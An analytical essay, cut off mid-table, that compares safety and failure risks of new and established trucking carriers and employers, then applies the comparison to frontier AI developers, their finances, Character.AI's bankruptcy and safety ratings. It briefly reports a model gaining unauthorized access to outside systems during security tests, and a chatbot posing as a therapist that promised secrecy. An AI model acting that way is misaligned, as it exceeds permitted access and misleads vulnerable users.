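Chance matters less in trucking than in aviation because there are far more companies to study. GAO had 79 new airlines, whereas 508,638 truck and bus companies were registered to operate across American state lines in September 1999, about 90,700 more than two years earlier. The harder problem is comparing new and old companies fairly, because they differ in size, how far they drive and how often they are inspected.

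Regulators call these companies motor carriers. A new entrant is a carrier that has recently registered for interstate work, so some new entrants have already been operating within one state for years.

### A safety learning curve

In 1988 Thomas Corsi and Philip Fanara examined government reviews of for-hire carriers, which haul other people's goods. The table gives their results as reported in *Background to New Entrant Safety Fitness Assurance Process* (2000), a history of this research by the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center.

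| | Certified 1985 or later | Certified July 1980 to 1984 | Certified before July 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Controls drivers' hours effectively | 16.8% | 35.0% | 37.0% |
| Follows vehicle inspection procedures | 29.3% | 46.8% | 40.7% |
| Has a driver safety training program | 17.4% | 32.0% | 33.7% |

Corsi and Fanara found that the newest carriers had a crash rate 47 percent higher than the oldest carriers. They called the pattern a safety learning curve and recommended that carriers show they have a risk management program before the authorities certify them. But they compared different companies at one point in time, so the pattern could equally be explained by the worst carriers closing early.

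A follow-up in 1995 also found that carriers' crash rates fell with age, from 0.505 per million miles in the first year to 0.411 after the tenth, but it found no relation between a carrier's age and its official safety ratings. The researchers later discovered that they had counted only preventable crashes, and that the official definition of a crash had changed during the period their data covered.

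The Volpe Center's *New Entrant Safety Research* (1998) avoided both errors, and this time the results for crashes and rule-breaking differed. According to the Federal Highway Administration's summary of the study, carriers aged one to three had 0.758 crashes per million miles, only 13 percent more than carriers older than eight. Carriers aged five to six had the highest rate, 0.818. The researchers concluded that crashes did not follow a learning curve.

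Violations fell steadily with carrier age. Inspectors found 128.8 serious violations of safety management rules per 1,000 drivers at carriers in their first year, 33.4 at those aged one to three, and 3.3 at those older than eight.

That is a 39-fold difference, but counting violations per driver probably exaggerates it. Suppose inspectors record one violation when a carrier has no drug-testing program for its drivers. That is 500 violations per 1,000 drivers for a carrier with two drivers, but only 10 for a carrier with 100. Because most new carriers are small, the rate would fall with age even if old and new carriers were equally likely to lack a program. Serious violations of the rules on drivers, which a large carrier has more chances to break, fell from 9.8 to 2.1 per 1,000 drivers. This much smaller decline still suggests that new carriers did comply less.

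The lack of a gap in crash rates between new and older carriers could be partly due to an error in measuring age. The researchers dated each carrier from the day its registration form entered a federal database. When the Volpe Center surveyed recently registered carriers, it found that companies hauling their own goods had often been operating for some time before they registered. Many thought of themselves as builders or shopkeepers, not as motor carriers. Counting these companies as new makes new and older carriers look more alike than they are. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because for-hire carriers register more promptly and their crash rates didn't fall steadily with age either.

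### Counting only carriers that had crashed twice

*Analysis of New Entrant Motor Carrier Safety Performance and Compliance Using SafeStat* (Wright, 2000) reported a much larger gap in crashes. SafeStat was a federal system that ranked carriers on their crashes, drivers, vehicles and safety management. Of the carriers registered for less than two years, 47.7 percent fell in the worst quarter of the crash ranking, compared with 23.7 percent of older carriers.

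However, SafeStat gave a crash score only to carriers with at least two crashes, which makes small carriers look dangerous. Suppose every truck averages 0.04 crashes a year. About 99 in 100 carriers with two trucks will have fewer than two crashes in two years and get no score. The other one will have a crash rate of at least 50 per 100 trucks a year, more than twelve times the true risk. A carrier with twenty trucks and two crashes would have a rate of only 5. Most new carriers had one or two trucks, so they could fill the bottom of the ranking without being any more dangerous than old ones.

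McNally reports in *FMCSA's New-Carrier Program Criticized* that the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, later attacked regulators for relying on "a faulty study that utilized SafeStat". The two-crash rule is a good reason not to use the 47.7 percent figure to measure how much more often new carriers crash.

Wright's figures on drivers come mostly from roadside inspections and traffic stops and don't depend on the two-crash rule. Of the new carriers, 55.2 percent fell in the worst quarter, against 26.9 percent of older ones. The gap was much smaller for vehicle condition, at 34.1 percent against 27.1 percent.

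New airlines had drawn extra attention from inspectors, but new trucking companies drew less than older ones did. Wright estimates that about 1.2 percent of new carriers had an on-site review in the two years before September 1999, compared with 3.4 percent of older carriers. Regulators used past data to choose which carriers to visit, and new carriers had too little of it.

### New carriers against old ones of similar size

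Until 2003 or so, a new carrier could start interstate work once it had registered and bought insurance.

Congress called for closer checks in 1999, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, issued the first rule for its New Entrant Program in 2002. A new carrier must now certify that it will follow the safety rules. According to the trade magazine Bulk Transporter, FMCSA then monitors the carrier for 18 months and audits it by checking its documents and safety data and interviewing its managers. The Idaho State Police, who do these audits in Idaho, aim to finish them within 12 months for most carriers and 120 days for passenger carriers.

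Stowe (2024), in *New Entrant Training and Testing*, presents FMCSA's comparison of 174,247 carriers that completed the program between 2015 and 2020 with 696,988 randomly chosen established carriers of similar size. In the 24 months after finishing, the new carriers had 8.64 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 4.26 for the established carriers. The new carriers had 0.26 fatal crashes per 100 vehicles, and the established carriers had 0.14.

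Chance can't explain this gap, because even if each new carrier had only one vehicle, the group would have had about 15,000 crashes. Size is also unlikely to explain it, since FMCSA matched the groups on size.

However, the comparison uses crashes per vehicle, not per mile. If a new carrier's long-haul truck covers 100,000 miles a year and an old carrier's local truck covers 50,000, the new carrier's truck will crash twice as often at the same risk per mile. The 1988 and 1998 studies, which did account for miles, found gaps of 47 and 13 percent between the youngest and oldest carriers. Wright also warned that many carriers on the federal register, especially old ones, were no longer operating. If FMCSA's control group included trucks that had stopped running, the group's crash rate would be too low.

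The comparison also tends to understate the difference, because it includes only new carriers that finished the program and leaves out those that closed or lost their registration in the first 18 months. Even so, the new carriers crashed twice as often per vehicle. This is the best evidence that young trucking companies have more crashes, although the difference per mile may be well short of double.

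Stowe also reports that new entrants' share of fatal truck and bus crashes rose from 4.6 percent in 2017 to 7.4 percent in 2022, when their crashes killed 494 people. An increase in new carriers would raise this share even if each carrier was as safe as before.

EHS Today's *NTSB* describes a crash in which an inexperienced driver, impaired by cocaine, pulled slowly onto an interstate with an unlit trailer. The co-driver, who should have been supervising from the passenger seat, was in the sleeper berth. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver, DelCar Trucking's poor oversight, and FMCSA's failure to ensure that new carriers were safe. In 2012 Congress told the government to make new carriers pass a written test. Twelve years later, according to Stowe's presentation, FMCSA was ten years behind schedule and still comparing ways to do it.

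### Two training projects in Montana

FMCSA has twice tested training for new carriers in Montana. If inexperience causes crashes, teaching their managers what experienced carriers know should prevent some crashes.

In the first project, in 2005 and 2006, an instructor spent half a day with each of 221 carriers. The instructor also suggested that each carrier prepare the records a safety audit requires and have them checked in a mock audit. 117 carriers did this and 104 did not. Over three and a half years of data, the two trained groups had 0.060 and 0.065 crashes per driver, compared with 0.112 in a control group of 6,434 untrained new carriers.

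The second project, from 2010 to 2012, trained 243 carriers in groups. According to FMCSA's *Overview of Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Safety Training Research* (2015), the project added more detailed teaching and discussion among the trainees. Each carrier also met a business mentor, who advised on how to afford compliance and stay in business. This time 204 carriers completed the mock audit, and the analysis covers 170 of them.

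| | Trained carriers (170) | Control group (11,561) |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per driver | 0.067 | 0.085 |
| Inactive within 600 days | 6.5% | 22.5% |
| Failed safety audit, 2011 | 5.6% | 39.2% |
| Failed safety audit, 2012 | 3.6% | 25.2% |
| Failed safety audit, 2013 | 3.3% | 17.1% |

Stowe reports a 26.87 percent reduction in crashes, but a fall from 0.085 to 0.067 is a reduction of 21.2 percent. Stowe's figure divides the difference by the trained carriers' rate, so it measures how many more crashes the control group had. The result was statistically significant only at the 90 percent level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use.

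Both projects were voluntary, and careful managers are more likely to give up a day for safety training. Their firms would probably have had fewer crashes than others even without the training. In the second project, the share of invited carriers that agreed to take part fell from 59 percent near the start to 8 percent at the end. FMCSA attributes this largely to a relaxation of its audits, which left new carriers with less to fear from them. The analysis also excluded carriers that attended but didn't finish, which further favored diligent carriers.

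The first project's results suggest that self-selection mattered. Carriers that skipped the homework did no better in roadside inspections than the control group, yet they had nearly the same low crash rate as carriers that did the homework. Perhaps half a day of teaching prevents crashes without improving compliance. But the carriers that accepted the training may have been safer to begin with, or Montana's roads may be safer, since FMCSA drew the control group from nearby states. In the second project, the trained carriers also had fewer crashes than Montana carriers that had declined the training. Comparing carriers within Montana removes the difference in roads but makes self-selection a bigger problem, because one group chose the training and the other refused it.

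The survival gap is also biased because a carrier that closed in its second month never reached the mock audit. Suppose carriers in the control group closed at a steady rate, trained carriers had to last 120 days to finish the course, and FMCSA counted the 600 days from registration. At the control group's rate, about 18 percent of the trained carriers would still have closed in the remaining 480 days. Only 11 carriers, or 6.5 percent, did, so this bias explains only a small part of the gap. Self-selection could explain more, since owners who expect to close soon have little reason to attend.

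FMCSA could have avoided most of these problems by choosing at random which carriers to invite, then comparing all the carriers it invited, including those that refused, with those it did not invite. The projects show that carriers willing to train do better than others, but the effect of the training itself remains uncertain.

### New firms or new workers?

Workers' compensation claims allow a test outside transport. The Institute for Work & Health (2009), a Canadian research organization, describes a study of Ontario firms by Emile Tompa and Miao Fang. Between 1998 and 2002, firms that had opened in the current or previous year had 25 percent more claims per full-time worker than other firms, after adjustment for the risk of their industry and other factors. For injuries that cost the worker at least a day's work the gap was 13 percent, as Seabury, Mendeloff and Neuhauser (2014) note in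 *Is Occupational Injury Risk Higher at New Firms?*

New workers could account for much of this. In Ontario in 2000, workers in their first month in a job had four times as many lost-time claims as those who had held their jobs for more than a year, and workers in their second month had about twice as many. In a later review by the Institute for Work & Health, four of six studies found a higher risk of acute injury among workers in their first year, but two did not.

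Suppose a worker's risk is four times the normal level in the first month on the job, twice the normal level in the second, and normal after that. If everyone at a firm starts on its opening day, the average risk in the firm's first year is (4 + 2 + 10) / 12, or 1.33 times the normal level. An old firm that replaces a fifth of its staff every year would average 1.07 times the normal level. The new firm's injury rate would therefore be 25 percent higher even if it trained and supervised people just as well. This matches Ontario's figure partly by luck, since that figure also covers firms in their second year.

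This effect resembles the first of Stinchcombe's reasons, that members must learn their roles, but it also occurs in old firms that hire many people at once. Ontario firms whose workforce had grown by more than a quarter in a year had 8 percent more claims than firms of stable size. Formal training may not make up for new workers' inexperience, since in another survey more than 75 percent of Canadian employees in their first year with an employer said they had received no safety training.

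### Pennsylvania's missing injuries

Seabury and colleagues looked for the same effect in Pennsylvania, using compensation claims from 2001 to 2005 for firms with a single workplace. At first, across all these firms, they found little relation between a firm's age and the risk of an injury that kept a worker off work. If anything, newer firms seemed less likely to have one.

They then restricted the analysis to firms that had reported at least one injury in 2000. Among these, the risk of injury in later years fell as firms got older. Seabury and colleagues think that new firms often fail to report injuries, perhaps because they don't know the rules. Suppose a new firm has 5 injuries per 100 workers and reports 60 percent of them, while an old firm has 4 per 100 and reports 90 percent. The new firm would look safer, with 3 recorded injuries per 100 workers compared with 3.6 at the old one.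 A firm that has already reported an injury knows how to report one, so restricting the comparison to such firms should remove much of the distortion.

The restriction could also create a false effect of age, in much the same way as SafeStat's two-crash rule. If half of all five-person firms injured 1 percent of their workers a year and the other half injured 5 percent, about four-fifths of the firms with an injury in a given year would belong to the more dangerous half. Almost every firm with 500 workers would have an injury each year, so the restriction would hardly change that group. Young firms are mostly small, so unless the analysis fully adjusts for size, the young firms that remain will be unusually dangerous. The restricted group also leaves out every firm founded after 2000, so it can't show how risky a firm's first months are.

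Deaths are much harder to leave unreported. Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues (2006) found in *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* that the smallest workplaces had the highest death rates. Among workplaces of the same size, the size of the firm that owned them made little difference. New firms usually have one small workplace, so some of their extra risk probably comes from the size of that workplace and would affect an old firm with five workers just as much.

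### What new employers do about safety

In *How new businesses get their start in workplace health and safety*, Robson (2026) surveyed 351 businesses with employees that had registered in Ontario between 2022 and 2024. She asked about nine basic steps, such as making safety rules, identifying hazards and training every employee. By her measure, 36 percent had not begun to manage safety, and some of these exposed their workers to hazards such as heights or chemicals. The Institute for Work & Health's *New small businesses often lack basic safety management, IWH study finds* reports that only a tenth had taken all nine steps.

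Businesses that had been registered for longer were no more likely to have begun setting up a safety program (p = 0.98). The strongest predictors were how much the owner or manager knew about workplace safety and how confident they felt about handling it. One extra point on a three-point scale of knowledge went with a 48 percent higher chance of having begun. This is evidence against the idea that firms pick up safe practices just by staying in business, at least in their first two or three years. However, Robson questioned each business only once, so some owners may have gained their knowledge and confidence by setting up a safety program.

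The survey had a low response rate and left out the least hazardous industries. It measured precautions rather than injuries. It also covered only new businesses, so we can't tell whether old businesses of the same size do any better.

### Are the survivors the safer firms?

Evidence from Oregon counts against the idea that risk falls with age because dangerous firms close early. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, which followed more than 100,000 organizations over 25 years, found that those providing a safe workplace were less likely to survive. According to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*, organizations with injury claims lasted up to 56 percent longer than those without. This comparison calls for caution because a firm that stays open longer has more time to have a claim. If every firm had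 a 2 percent chance of a claim each year, about 33 percent of those that lasted twenty years would have one, compared with 4 percent of those that lasted two. The researchers controlled for factors including growth, industry and output per worker, but these controls alone would not remove that problem. According to Oregon State University, costly claims were more likely to harm the survival of young, small or fast-growing firms. Market pressure may therefore hurt dangerous new firms more than dangerous older ones, but neither result justifies treating a firm's survival as a sign that it is safe.

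### Where newness shows

New carriers differ most clearly from established ones in activities that depend on knowing local rules. Wright's data on Canadian and Mexican carriers are useful evidence on this point because most of those newly registered in the United States already had experience at home. The table shows the share of carriers that ranked in the worst quarter for roadside inspections.

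| Home country | Drivers: new entrants | Drivers: established | Vehicles: new entrants | Vehicles: established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52.6% | 24.3% | 32.8% | 27.0% |
| Canada | 50.3% | 35.0% | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| Mexico | 40.8% | 29.7% | 58.7% | 58.9% |

For vehicles, the carrier's home country mattered far more than how long it had been registered. A Canadian carrier crossing the border for the first time already has trucks, mechanics and maintenance routines, but its drivers still have to learn American rules. That may be why new entrants from all three countries did worse on drivers. So an experienced company entering a new field can be competent in one part of its work and inexperienced in another.

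Entry requirements may also matter. New commuter airlines, which needed FAA approval to fly, were about as safe as established ones, whereas the trucking firms in the studies of 1988 to 2000 faced no comparable test. But approval is not always enough, since new large airlines also had it and were still less safe than established ones.

Requiring safety measures before a business opens can work better than giving advice. The Institute for Work & Health's *IWH study reveals gaps in health and safety knowledge about new businesses* (2026) describes a search for safety programs that could help new businesses. The search found only one designed specifically for them, and it was for nail salons in the Boston area, where workers breathe in chemicals. Health officials spent six years telling salons about ventilation, with limited success. They then required new salons to install it before opening,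 which worked better.

The measured difference between new and established firms also depends on who records the harm. State authorities report serious truck crashes whether or not the carrier understands its duties, and roadside inspectors record what they find. An injury claim, however, usually depends on a worker and an employer who know how to file one. Seabury and colleagues suspect that new employers in Pennsylvania underreport injuries. If new employers in Ontario underreport as much, the true gap in Ontario is larger than 13 percent.

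## In what sense are frontier AI developers new, and how do they fail?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Such a company can be old in one respect and new in another. Google, for example, has been in business since 1998 but formed its present AI laboratory only in 2023.

### Four kinds of age

The age of the legal company matters to creditors and customers because an old company usually has income from other products and long-standing dealings with suppliers. The laboratory inside the company may be much younger, and its age shows how long the researchers have had to settle who does what. The founders may have worked together elsewhere, so their shared experience can be older than the organization. The activity also has its own age, just as the plan behind an American commune could be older than the commune.

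| Developer | Company | AI laboratory | Founders' shared experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1998 (Google) | 2010 (DeepMind), merged with Google Brain in 2023 | Two of DeepMind's three founders met at University College London |
| Meta | 2004 | 2013, with a new laboratory in 2025 | The 2025 laboratory hired from several rivals |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 2017 | Researchers already at Alibaba |
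| OpenAI | 2015 | 2015 | Founders came from Google, Stripe and several universities |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 2019 | A research group at Tsinghua University |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2021 | Colleagues at OpenAI |
| xAI | 2023 | 2023 | Recruits from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and elsewhere |
| Mistral | 2023 | 2023 | Two colleagues from Meta and one founder from Google DeepMind |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 2023 | Colleagues at the hedge fund High-Flyer |
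| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | 2024 | Two of the three founders came from OpenAI |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | 2024 | Both founders came from Google DeepMind |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | 2025 | Mostly former OpenAI staff |

Which developer is older depends on whether you count from the founding of the parent company, the original laboratory or the current organization. Google is 23 years older than Anthropic, and DeepMind is 11 years older. But Google DeepMind, formed by merging two laboratories that each had their own managers and habits, is two years younger than Anthropic.

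Running a public AI assistant is new to every developer in the table. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and the eight other developers founded before 2024 released their own assistants within about fifteen months. Google has therefore had little more practice at this than Anthropic.

This limits what a new developer can borrow from older ones. A new building firm could hire a mason who knew his job because guilds had long ago settled what masons do. But nobody can hire an engineer with twenty years' experience of keeping advanced models inside their test environments, because no developer has been doing it for that long.

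Established developers are still working out such routines. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its model gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. The company also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Established AI developers are at most a few years ahead of newcomers, far less than the decades of routines that separated established airlines from new ones in 1979.

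### What a founding team brings with it

A team that leaves an older laboratory together avoids some of the problems Stinchcombe described. If eight people who have trained large models together start a company, they already know who watches a training run overnight, who may stop it and whose warnings to take seriously. Anthropic began in much this way, since several of its seven founders had worked on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

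But founders can only bring routines that their old laboratory had. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI about two years before ChatGPT came out, so they couldn't have learned there how to run a chatbot with millions of users, some of whom try to misuse it. They also needed lawyers, accountants, sales staff and security officers, most of whom would have been strangers.

There is little direct evidence that new organizations fail less often when their members have worked together before. In Yang and Aldrich's survey, ventures whose owners had already worked together did not do measurably better, although experience in the same industry did help. But most of those ventures were tiny and had much less to coordinate than an AI laboratory does.

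Fast hiring soon dilutes whatever the founders shared. According to Nolan, Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. It had started with seven people less than six years earlier, so its staff doubled about every seven months on average. If a company grows steadily at that pace and nobody leaves, half its staff at any time have been there for less than seven months. Anthropic probably grew faster at first and more slowly later, so the share of newcomers in 2026 was presumably smaller. But even in a company that doubles once a year, half the staff are in their first year. In Ontario, firms that had grown by more than a quarter in a year had more injury claims than stable ones.

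An established AI laboratory can become new again when its leaders and technical staff leave. In August 2024, Google hired the two founders of Character.AI, a company whose users chat with artificial characters, along with a team of about 30 researchers, according to BTW Media. Siegler (2026) reports in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* that Disney hired the company's chief executive in September 2026 and that he took many of his technical staff with him. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, his successor had been in the job for less than a month.

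### Two developers founded in 2021

AI developers often start with far more money than other new firms. Under both the honeymoon argument and the random-walk model, they should therefore have a liability of adolescence, with the risk of failure peaking late, perhaps two or three years after founding.

Former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic started the same year, but the two companies had very different outcomes. *Google’s hiring of Character.AI’s founders is the latest sign* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Character.AI raised $150 million in March 2023 at a $1 billion valuation, when it had no revenue.

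Character.AI's bankruptcy papers show that it spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays figures first published by 404 Media. At that rate, $150 million would last about eleven months. The company's total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million.

The company cut its computing costs from $10 million a month in 2025 to about $7 million a month from January to August 2026, partly by adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of developing its own. It also added advertising and in-app purchases. But in August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and many employees had quit because they doubted it would survive. Like the bakery whose bread kept improving, it had too many rivals. Goldman noted in 2024 that competitors could easily enter the market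 for chatbot companions and that their number was growing.

Harm to users also contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy. Families sued the company after teenagers died by suicide or harmed themselves, and it settled those cases in January 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". But Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. The company would probably have failed without the lawsuits, though later.

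Anthropic was still making an operating loss in 2026, but its revenue had overtaken its spending on computing, its largest expense. It took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and just over two dollars in the second quarter of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Nolan reports that in the first half of 2026 its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, the first time they had brought in more than they used.

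Money keeps a developer alive, but investors also give most to developers that look likely to survive, so Anthropic's larger funding does not fully explain its survival. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total it has raised at $141 billion, including $65 billion from one round in May 2026, when its sales were already rising fast.

### How long would the money last?

OpenAI's survival depends on raising more money. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that the company had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The loss grew from $10.1 billion the previous quarter but fell from 150 to 109 percent of revenue.

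A loss of $10.9 billion a quarter is about $44 billion a year. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that valuation, it could cover a year of losses by selling new shares worth about 3.5 percent of the company, or 7 percent if the valuation fell by half. OpenAI's ability to cover its losses therefore depends largely on investors' confidence, which can disappear faster than cash. Character.AI was losing about $100 million a year in 2026, a tenth of its 2023 valuation, but by then nobody would pay close to that valuation.

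Anthropic has more cash and much smaller losses. Tully gives its cash and short-term investments as $122 billion, and expected its stock market listing to raise about $100 billion more. Dina reports a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. If nothing else changed, $122 billion would cover losses of that size for more than fifty years.

But Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion, according to Tully, and can't cancel 70 percent of them by value. It must pay that $441 billion, about six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, even if it doesn't need the capacity. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments at roughly $800 billion. Either way, the commitments are several times the cash. If its revenue disappointed, Anthropic could not easily halve its spending on computing, as Character.AI did.

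Some of the companies that Anthropic depends on are also its rivals. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also has computing contracts with SpaceX, which owns xAI. It therefore has the outside ties that Stinchcombe thought new organizations lacked, but a supplier with its own AI models may have less reason than other suppliers to help a customer through a bad year.

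These buffers make either company unlikely to close soon, but they don't show that the risk has passed. OpenAI is almost eleven years old and still spends about twice what it earns. Each round of investment acts as a new endowment and can begin another honeymoon, so its risk of failure might peak when investors stop funding it, whatever its age. If investors lost faith in AI as a whole, developers founded years apart could run out of money at the same time.

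### Exits that don't count as deaths

So far, few well-known AI developers have simply closed. More often, a larger company has hired the staff or absorbed the whole business.

| Developer | Approximate age | What happened | What became of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 2 years | Microsoft hired its chief executive and much of its staff in March 2024 | Carried on with a different business |
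| Adept | 2½ years | Amazon hired most of its staff and licensed its technology in June 2024 | Carried on with few staff |
| Character.AI | Almost 3 years | Google hired its founders and licensed its technology in August 2024 | Carried on, then went bankrupt in October 2026 |
| xAI | Almost 3 years | SpaceX, which Elon Musk also controls, absorbed it in February 2026 | Became part of SpaceX, which still develops its models |

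In the first three cases, the buyer paid for people and a technology license instead of buying the company. BTW Media puts Microsoft's payment at $650 million. According to OODA Loop (2024), Amazon paid about $330 million, which with Adept's remaining cash was enough to repay Adept's investors. Google and Character.AI considered an outright purchase but concluded that regulators would probably block it. Estimates of Google's payment range from $2 billion (OODA Loop) to $2.7 billion (Siegler), at least twice Character.AI's last valuation.

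Even so, Inflection and Adept stopped competing at the frontier, and Character.AI eventually stopped developing its own large models. A 2024 list of closed companies would have included none of the three. Sales were so rare in Yang and Aldrich's survey that how they were counted hardly mattered, but among AI developers that choice can change the whole result.

Seven of the developers discussed here started between 2021 and 2023: Anthropic, Character.AI, Inflection, Adept, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. None left the field or lost its independence in its first two years. In the third year, four of the seven left the field, lost their independence or lost their founders to a larger company, a hazard of 57 percent. The hazard is 14 percent if only companies that stopped being separate count, because xAI is the only one, and zero if only closures count.

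By the broadest definition, this looks like the adolescent peak that large endowments should produce, but the seven companies are not a fair sample. A laboratory that ran out of money in its first year, before releasing anything, would probably not have been well known enough to include, so the lack of exits in the first two years is partly a product of left truncation. Three of the four exits also came within six months of one another in 2024, among companies of nearly the same age, so we can't tell whether age three is dangerous or 2024 was a bad year for young AI developers.

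xAI's absorption doesn't fit neatly with the others either. Its models remained in development, and MITSMR Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives the company's new name as SpaceXAI. Because Musk controlled both companies, we can infer little from the sale about what an independent buyer would have paid. The sale may have been a rescue or just a reorganization.

Treating these exits as right-censored would not solve the problem, because the firms that left may have been closer to failure than those that stayed. What remained of Character.AI failed 26 months after the Google deal. But losing its founders may have contributed, so the failure doesn't prove that the company would have failed without the deal.

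Statistics on company deaths can also miss failures inside large companies. Meta introduced its own AI characters in October 2023 and discontinued them within a year, according to Goldman. A startup whose only product was these characters would have closed. Meta had other income, so its failure was not counted.

### What a failed developer leaves behind

A bankrupt airline can sell each plane to only one buyer, but an AI developer can license the same model to several companies and then sell it to another. Reuters' *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI* (2024) reports that Google received a non-exclusive license to Character.AI's language model technology that year. In Character.AI's bankruptcy sale, Disney bid $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million and is to receive the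 models along with the chatbot service, according to Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

The buyer would also receive users' private conversations. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale, and that the data include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Character.AI replied that it would transfer the data only so that people could keep using their accounts. It also said it would leave out the accounts of users under 18, which protects children only if the company knows which users are children.

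Some Character.AI users may have confided in chatbots because of promises the company never authorized. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a test in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". Jones also asks whether the company had the right to collect all the data it used to build its models. If it didn't, a sale would pass the problem on to the buyer along with the models.

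Bankruptcy courts try to get a good price for creditors, and conditions on how a buyer may use customer data can lower that price. In Character.AI's bankruptcy, 39 states, the District of Columbia and the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for an independent privacy adviser. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but didn't require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The states also proposed nine conditions for any sale, but the company's draft sale contract contained none of them, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The court could still impose conditions at the sale hearing, scheduled for December 7 and 8, 2026.

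Character.AI says the buyer will maintain its safety and privacy standards. Dupré reports that the buyer was incorporated on November 13, 2026, one day before Character.AI chose it to make the opening bid. If the sale goes through, a company a few weeks old will run a four-year-old service with millions of users. Many of the people who used to monitor users' conversations have left, so the buyer's staff may have to learn how to do it with little help.

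A promise built into a developer's corporate structure may be even harder to pass on. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its charter commits it to developing AI responsibly, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of its board. These rules bind Anthropic, so a company that bought only its models would presumably not inherit the rules or Anthropic's safety framework unless the sale contract or a law required it.

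Safety duties written into contracts can also be lost when a developer goes bankrupt. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, notes that some AI licenses combine rights to the technology with obligations about how to govern the model. American bankruptcy law generally lets a bankrupt company abandon contracts that both sides are still carrying out. A customer that relied on the developer to monitor for misuse might then have a claim for money but no one to do the monitoring.

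## Do younger AI developers have weaker safety practices?

Regulators collect accident rates for trucking companies, but no authority does so for AI developers. Researchers have instead rated developers' precautions, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting employees who report problems. Like Robson's survey of new employers in Ontario, these ratings can show which developers have taken recommended steps but not which cause less harm.

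The main evidence comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
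| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
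| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for model behavior, reports to governments, positions on legislation |

The evidence goes up to June 3, 2026, and is mostly public documents, news reports and benchmark results. The institute also sent each of the nine companies a 35-question survey, and five answered.

Seven specialists in machine learning and AI governance then gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew best. They graded against absolute standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score between 0 (F) and 4.3 (A+).

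Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company whose leaders dismiss such risks might have scored higher with a different panel.

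### Company age and score

The table gives all nine grades. Companies are ranked by founding date, and Google DeepMind ranks as the oldest because the ranking uses Google's date. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral were all founded in 2023, so each gets the average of the last three ranks.

| Company | Grade | Score | Rank by score | Rank by age (1 = oldest) | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
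| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
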